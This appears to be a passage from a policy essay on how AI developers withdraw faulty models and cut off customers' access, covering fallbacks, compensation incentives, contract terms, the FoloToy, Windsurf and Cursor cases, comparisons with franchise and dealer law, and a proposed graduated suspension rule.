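The evidence suggests that a filter would have been enough from the start. Anthropic found several less capable models could spot the same software flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this finding, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response was disproportionate. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

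The withdrawal also had drawbacks for safety. Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 cybersecurity leaders called for its reversal because it took a tool away from defenders. The damage could have been much worse. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) points out that Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its chatbot Galactica after three days, before other products relied on them. They also worry that companies will become less willing to pull a model as more products come to need it.

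Suppose ten pharmacy chatbots use a model that gives wrong doses, seriously harming two people a day, and the model takes ten days to repair. Suppose that if the chatbots are withdrawn without a replacement, one person a day is seriously harmed by missing urgent advice. Pharmacists could take over the dose questions immediately but would need a week's notice to take over everything. A filter for dose questions misses 5% of them.

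| Choice | People harmed by wrong doses | People harmed by losing the chatbot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model running during the repair | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Suspend it after a week's notice | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Suspend it at once, without a fallback | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Filter out dose questions and send them to pharmacists | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If losing the chatbots harmed three people a day, suspending the model at once would harm 30 people, which is worse than doing nothing. If the pharmacists could take over everything on the first day, suspending it at once would harm nobody. How quickly to withdraw a model therefore depends heavily on the preparations other companies made before the fault appeared.

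Which customers should lose access first also depends on the kind of danger. When a model could help someone build biological weapons, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping it available to an approved list of safety-critical customers and moving everyone else to an older model. This makes sense for misuse, because safety-critical customers such as hospitals are unlikely to be building weapons. But if the danger is that the model recommends a wrong dose, the hospital should lose the faulty function first, while a company that uses the model to write advertisements can keep using it.

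Developers and governments need to agree on such distinctions before an emergency. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. A shared scale might have prevented some of the confusion in June. But this one covers deliberate attacks. A chatbot's misreading of an honest question would need a separate scale, based on how often the error occurs, how badly it could hurt someone and whether the user would notice.

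### Who should keep a fallback, and who should pay?

Each company can prepare for a different part of the problem. The developer or reseller can keep the previous version running for some months after each release, since one old version can serve thousands of customers. The integrator knows which functions its customers can't do without, so it should keep a tested alternative for those. The deployer can keep people available to take over. O'Brien and colleagues propose writing such plans into contracts for safety-critical uses, with a return to human operators as one option.

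An automatic switch like Cosmic's is convenient for website text but risky for medical advice, because the replacement model may handle doses differently. Gartner advises companies to pause any work that cannot tolerate lower quality or changed safety behaviour, and says that for some processes the only real fallback is a person. The chatbot company should therefore run its dose tests on the alternative model in advance, and repeat them whenever either model changes. Choosing an alternative from another developer would also be sensible. Older Claude models remained available after the June order, but a fault in a developer's training data could affect all its models at once.

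Requiring the developer to compensate everyone who loses access could discourage a necessary suspension, even though such compensation sounds fair, especially when the developer caused the fault. Suppose suspending a model for a week would cost integrators €3 million, and leaving it on would cause €4 million in injuries, of which the developer expects to pay only €1 million. Suspension is better overall, but a developer that had to compensate the integrators would save €2 million by leaving the model on. If it also had to pay for all the injuries, it would suspend the model.

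Until injured people can reliably recover their losses from developers, contracts should let a developer suspend a dangerous model without owing its customers much more than a refund. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a clause that does this. The clause should cover only genuine safety measures, so that a developer can't use it to retire an unprofitable model overnight. The developer should also explain the danger promptly and offer a replacement if it has one.

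When a government orders a model withdrawn, the withdrawal may not be the fault of anyone in the chain. The State of AI concluded that no enterprise contract had protected customers in June. Anthropic offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), which was repeating a Forbes report. Those refunds would not cover the cost to an integrator whose staff spent the weekend rewriting software. Insurance could cover some of this loss, and keeping a second model ready would avoid much of it.

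### Correcting the chatbot in case B

In case B, the pharmacy chain can act before anyone knows the cause. When the family complains on 5 March, the chain can take the chatbot off its website and send patients to a pharmacist. The chatbot company hears about the complaint a week later. It should then block individual dose advice in every pharmacy that uses the product, including those with no complaints, and tell them why. It can do this within hours without anyone's permission.

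The company can then test the base model separately. If only the fine-tuned version gives wrong doses, the company can return to an earlier version that passes its tests. The developer needs to hear about the problem but doesn't have to withdraw anything.

If the base model also gives wrong doses, the developer should warn every integrator, through the resellers where necessary, and supply a filter or a corrected version. It should suspend the model for everyone, including the law firm and the bank, only if the danger is serious and milder measures don't work, for example because no filter can reliably catch the model's mistakes with numbers. The developer should also repay the chatbot company's reasonable costs of correcting its product, just as a car maker can claim from the supplier of a bad part, although the liability cap in their contract may prevent this.

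With an open-weight model, the developer could only publish the warning and the corrected weights. Each chatbot company would have to install the new version itself, and a company that had gone out of business could not. The pharmacy chain therefore needs its own way to switch the chatbot off.

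## Ending a customer's access and the limits on that power

When the danger comes from one company's product, a developer can suspend or end that company's access without withdrawing the model from other customers. The company may not survive losing access, and the developer sometimes has commercial reasons to want it gone. Some US laws restrict a supplier's power to drop a franchisee or dealer that depends on it, but AI developers are mostly bound only by their own contracts.

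### What the contracts allow

The table compares Anthropic's terms for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, which AWS publishes, with OpenAI's *Business Terms*. The OpenAI version is undated, and OpenAI may have revised it since.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounds for suspension** | A reasonable belief that the customer "or any User" is breaking the rules, that someone is attacking the service, or that supply is illegal or would cost materially more | A legal requirement, a security risk or "other credible risk of harm or liability", or repeated or material policy violations |
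| **Notice of suspension** | Reasonable efforts to give written notice, with no deadline | Reasonable efforts to give notice and a chance to resolve the issue first |
| **Termination for breach** | 30 days' notice, unless the customer fixes the breach in that time | The same, or without the 30 days on any of the grounds for suspension |
| **Termination without breach** | At any time, with 30 days' notice | No general right, but OpenAI can decline to renew a subscription |
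| **Challenge** | Up to 45 days of informal talks, then arbitration | Up to 60 days of informal talks, then arbitration |

Under both contracts, the chatbot company could lose all its access because of the one user in case A. Anthropic can suspend "any portion or all" of the service. OpenAI holds the customer responsible for everything its end users do, but it can also suspend a single end user. Neither contract requires the developer to try the narrower measure first.

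Anthropic's right to end a contract on 30 days' notice also makes its rules on breach less important, because a customer that has fixed every problem can still lose access without being told why.

Arbitration is slow for a company whose product has stopped working, and a small integrator could lose most of its customers in 45 days. Anthropic's terms let either side ask a court for an urgent order in the meantime. OpenAI's allow this only to stop abuse of its services or infringement of intellectual property, which is much more useful to OpenAI than to a customer that wants its access back. Even a customer that wins may recover little, because Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a suspension and OpenAI caps most claims at the previous year's fees.

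### FoloToy's teddy bear

FoloToy, a Singapore-based toymaker, sold a talking teddy bear called Kumma that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025 PIRG, a US consumer group, reported that the bear had explained how to find and light matches and discussed sex in detail when researchers prompted it. OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025).

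In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said it was enforcing its policies against any use that would "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old". It also said that it monitors developers and enforces these rules, but in this case it acted after outsiders had bought the toy and talked to it.

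FoloToy had first promised to pull only the Kumma bear. After OpenAI cut off its access, FoloToy suspended sales of all its products and began a safety audit, Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reported. Families who already owned a bear would have needed FoloToy to connect it to another model. Later that month, FoloToy put the bear back on sale and again offered OpenAI models to run it. It is less clear whether OpenAI checked the toy first.

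### Windsurf's possible buyer

Windsurf sold a coding assistant that let programmers choose among several companies' models. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of the Claude capacity it supplied directly to the company. Windsurf's chief executive complained that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice.

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan publicly said that a major reason for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude was the company's possible sale to OpenAI, according to *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a blog article credited to ChatGPT-6. Kaplan also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for long-term customers. Anthropic did not accuse Windsurf of misusing Claude.

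Windsurf's users could still use Claude through their own Anthropic accounts, and Windsurf kept some capacity through other suppliers. OpenAI never bought the company. Cognition, another maker of coding tools, bought it in July and announced, about six weeks after the cutoff, that Windsurf again had full access to the latest Claude models.

### Cursor's new owner

The coding assistant Cursor had used OpenAI's models for nearly four years when SpaceX bought it for $60 billion in August 2026. SpaceX also owns xAI, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would end the contract and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

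OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it "cannot be confident" that SpaceX would follow its terms. It explained that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. OpenAI relied on a clause that let it cancel within a limited time after a change of owner, and did not accuse Cursor itself of a breach.

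Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, replied that his company had "trusted their platform to be neutral infrastructure for our business", according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026). The blog reported that Cursor had roughly one million paying users. Far fewer would have noticed the loss, because OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of user traffic, according to Truell's comments in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克官宣复合！从放话断供到上架最强GPT，只用了96天* (2026).

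The cutoff never happened, because OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived and the companies announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, which Dunya News carried in 2026. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's existing models and gained Astra, a powerful new model that OpenAI had withheld. In return, OpenAI obtained stronger protections over the use of its models and their outputs. OpenAI also credited technical progress by both teams, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). Users therefore kept the models they already used, but went about three months without new ones they might otherwise have had.

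### How other laws limit termination

Franchisees and dealers often spend heavily on a business that works only with one supplier's goods or name. The supplier can then threaten to leave unless they accept worse terms, so legislatures have limited suppliers' power to terminate. The EU has similar rules for businesses that depend on online platforms.

| Law | Who it protects | When the supplier may terminate | Notice and time to fix the problem | Urgent danger |
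|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wisconsin Fair Dealership Law** | Dealers in Wisconsin | For good cause, which the supplier must prove | 90 days' written notice with reasons; 60 days to fix the problem | No express exception |
| **California Franchise Relations Act** | Franchisees | For good cause | At least 60 days for both | Immediate termination |
| **Automobile Dealers' Day in Court Act** (US federal) | Car dealers | For any reason, if it acts in good faith | None specified | No special rule |
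| **EU Platform-to-Business Regulation** | Businesses that reach consumers through online platforms | On grounds in the platform's terms | 30 days' notice with reasons to end the whole service | Immediate suspension, with reasons |

In Wisconsin, good cause usually means that the dealer failed to meet an essential and reasonable requirement or acted in bad faith. The supplier must also apply the requirement equally to similar dealers. Otherwise, a supplier could wait for a rival to break a rule, as almost any large business sometimes does, and use that as grounds to end the dealership. The state's supreme court has also accepted that a supplier's own economic difficulties can justify changing a dealership, as long as the change is essential, reasonable and non-discriminatory.

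Wisconsin's 60 days to fix a problem would be far too long for a dangerous AI product, and the state shortens the period only for matters such as unpaid bills. California's rule is better because franchisors, who must normally give franchisees time to fix a problem, can terminate immediately if they reasonably determine that continued operation will cause "an imminent danger to public health or safety". They can also do so in other cases, including when a franchisee keeps breaking the same rule.

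Under California law, a franchisee also needs the franchisor's consent to sell the franchise, but the franchisor can refuse only if the buyer does not meet its standards for new or renewing franchisees, which it must apply consistently. The franchisor therefore normally assesses whether it can trust the buyer before the sale goes through, when the buyer can still offer assurances or walk away.

Congress passed the car-dealer statute in 1956, after complaints that manufacturers were bullying dealers. It defines good faith as fair conduct that leaves each side free from coercion, intimidation or threats of either. Courts have generally required something close to a wrongful threat, so a termination that is merely harsh or unfair can be lawful. By analogy, a developer would fail this test if it told the chatbot company to stop offering a rival's models or lose access. It might pass if it ended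 the contract because the company offered those models but made no demand.

The EU regulation has applied since July 2020. A platform that suspends a business must give its reasons by the time the suspension starts. All but small platforms must also have an internal complaints process that the business can use. The 30-day notice requirement does not apply if the law requires faster action or the business has repeatedly broken the terms.

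In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing this EU regulation, arguing that newer laws on digital services and markets overlap with much of it. The proposal would keep some provisions temporarily because other EU laws refer to them. It was separate from the AI Act amendment of July 2026. The regulation applies until any repeal takes effect.

### Do any of these laws cover API customers?

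Dealer and franchise laws probably protect very few AI customers from losing access. The car-dealer statute covers only cars. In California, a franchise requires a fee, a marketing plan or system that the franchisor largely prescribes, and a close association with the franchisor's brand. A pharmacy chatbot with its own name and sales plan fails at least the last two requirements.

Wisconsin's law is broader because it can cover services and doesn't require a fee. A dealer must have the right to sell the supplier's goods or services, or to use its trademark, and share a "community of interest" with the supplier. Courts look for a continuing financial interest and real interdependence. An approved reseller in Wisconsin that earned most of its income from one developer's models would have a plausible claim. An integrator would struggle to make one, since it sells its own product and the developer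 could easily do without it.

The EU regulation covers services that help businesses make deals with consumers, such as app stores. It might cover a developer's directory where consumers find other companies' apps. Selling API access is different because the chatbot company buys a component and finds its own customers. EU rules on cloud services don't help that company either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, pointed out that they protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off.

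General contract law and competition law can also limit a supplier's power to end a customer's access. US courts read a duty of good faith into every contract, but they are reluctant to use it against a clear right to terminate. Competition law can be a stronger limit when the supplier dominates a market. Hetzscholdt describes an interim order in which the European Commission made Meta restore access to WhatsApp's business interface for other companies' AI assistants. A customer that can switch to another developer's model will find it much harder to prove that kind of dominance.

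### Should developers have a free hand?

The argument for few limits is strongest when somebody could soon be hurt. If the attacker in case A had help from the chatbot company's own staff, giving the company 60 days to cure the breach would also give them 60 more days of access. The developer often can't be sure what is happening and can't wait for a hearing to find out. If it risked paying damages whenever it was wrong, it would hesitate when it should act. Knowing they could easily lose their accounts also gives integrators a reason to be careful, particularly those with too little money to worry about lawsuits.

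But this argument supports fast suspension much more strongly than it supports letting a developer end a contract without giving reasons or reviewing its decision. California franchisors can act immediately to stop an imminent danger, even though they need good cause to end a franchise in other cases. Neither the Windsurf nor the Cursor cutoff was a response to an emergency.

The critics' first worry is that a developer may cite safety or a breach of its rules as a pretext for hurting a rival. The three cases don't prove that this has happened. Kaplan was open about the commercial reason for restricting Windsurf. OpenAI had documented grounds for distrusting SpaceX, but The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* also linked the decision to the feud between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Both motives could have been real, and an outsider can't tell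 how much each one mattered.

Developers' bans on building competing products make the two motives even harder to separate. According to Hetzscholdt, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 for breaching such a ban. Hetzscholdt notes that it is hard to distinguish copying from ordinary comparison of rival products. Requiring a developer to state specific facts would give a reviewer something to check and make the explanation harder to change later, though it would not reveal the developer's motives.

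The second worry is that integrators will hide problems. Suppose that access to a model is worth €500,000 to the chatbot company, which has found and corrected several wrong doses. If the company reports them, there is a 20% chance that the developer will cut it off. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that the developer will find out, in which case the developer will certainly cut it off.

| | Expected loss from reporting | Expected loss from hiding |
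|---|---|---|
| **Developer has a free hand** | €100,000 | €50,000 |
| **Developer rarely cuts off customers that report and correct a fault (2%)** | €10,000 | €50,000 |

The company does better by hiding the fault in the first row and by reporting it in the second. The developer could also make reporting the better choice by detecting more than 20% of hidden faults, but that would be hard with wrong doses, which look like ordinary answers. Nobody has measured how often integrators hide problems, and none of the three cases involved a concealed report. Still, the incentive to hide problems is obvious enough that a developer would be unwise to ignore it.

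### A graduated rule

A better rule would let developers act as fast as the danger requires and make them justify the decision afterwards. It could work like this:

1. **Serious danger.** The developer can suspend access immediately if it reasonably believes that waiting could lead to serious harm. It should suspend only one user or one feature if that is enough.
2. **Reasons.** Within one working day it tells the customer which rule and which facts it relied on, and what would restore access. It can leave out details that would help an attacker or that the law forbids it to reveal.
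3. **Review.** Within five working days, somebody who did not make the decision reviews it. If the customer disagrees with the result, it can go to a fast outside arbitrator, but the suspension continues in the meantime.
4. **Other breaches.** The customer has 30 days to fix the problem. The developer can terminate if the customer doesn't, or if it keeps repeating the breach.
5. **No breach.** The developer can still leave, but gives 90 days' notice and keeps existing models running during that time. It does not have to supply new ones.
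6. **Reports.** A prompt report is never a ground for termination by itself.

A developer that follows the first three steps in good faith should owe no damages if a suspension turns out to be unnecessary, but it would owe them if it invented the danger or refused to review its decision.

The full process should cover only customers that have given the developer their true identity, because unauthorised relays would exploit a month to correct each account. Resellers should follow the same rule when they cut off a customer. A developer that suspends a whole gateway because of serious danger should also make sure the gateway's customers hear about it, since they will have done nothing wrong and may need to switch to a fallback within hours.

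OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy would easily pass the first step. The bear was talking to children about matches and sex, and parents could not supervise every conversation. Suspending the whole company was reasonable until somebody knew whether its other toys had the same fault. The rule would have added more at the end of the suspension, when OpenAI would have had to say what FoloToy needed to fix and the reviewer could have put PIRG's questions to the bear again before access was restored. FoloToy's own audit is weaker evidence than a repeat test, because the company wanted its toys back on sale before Christmas.

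Windsurf would have had 90 days instead of fewer than five. Anthropic would still have been free to stop supplying a company that its main competitor might soon own, and a developer shouldn't have to support a rival forever. If computing power was short, Anthropic could have capped Windsurf's use at its existing level. The sale to OpenAI collapsed well within 90 days, so Windsurf's users might never have lost access.

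In the Cursor case, OpenAI did most of what the rule requires when a customer has not broken any terms: it gave 76 days' notice, stated its reasons publicly and kept existing models running. The rule would have required another 14 days' notice, but would have let OpenAI withhold Astra.

In its notice, OpenAI did not say what SpaceX could do to keep the contract. A developer that objects to a new owner should have to specify the assurances it wants, as California franchisors must specify their standards for a buyer. The December agreement suggests that some assurances were enough, although SpaceX might not have offered them without a deadline. The developer should therefore be able to give notice first and negotiate during the notice period.
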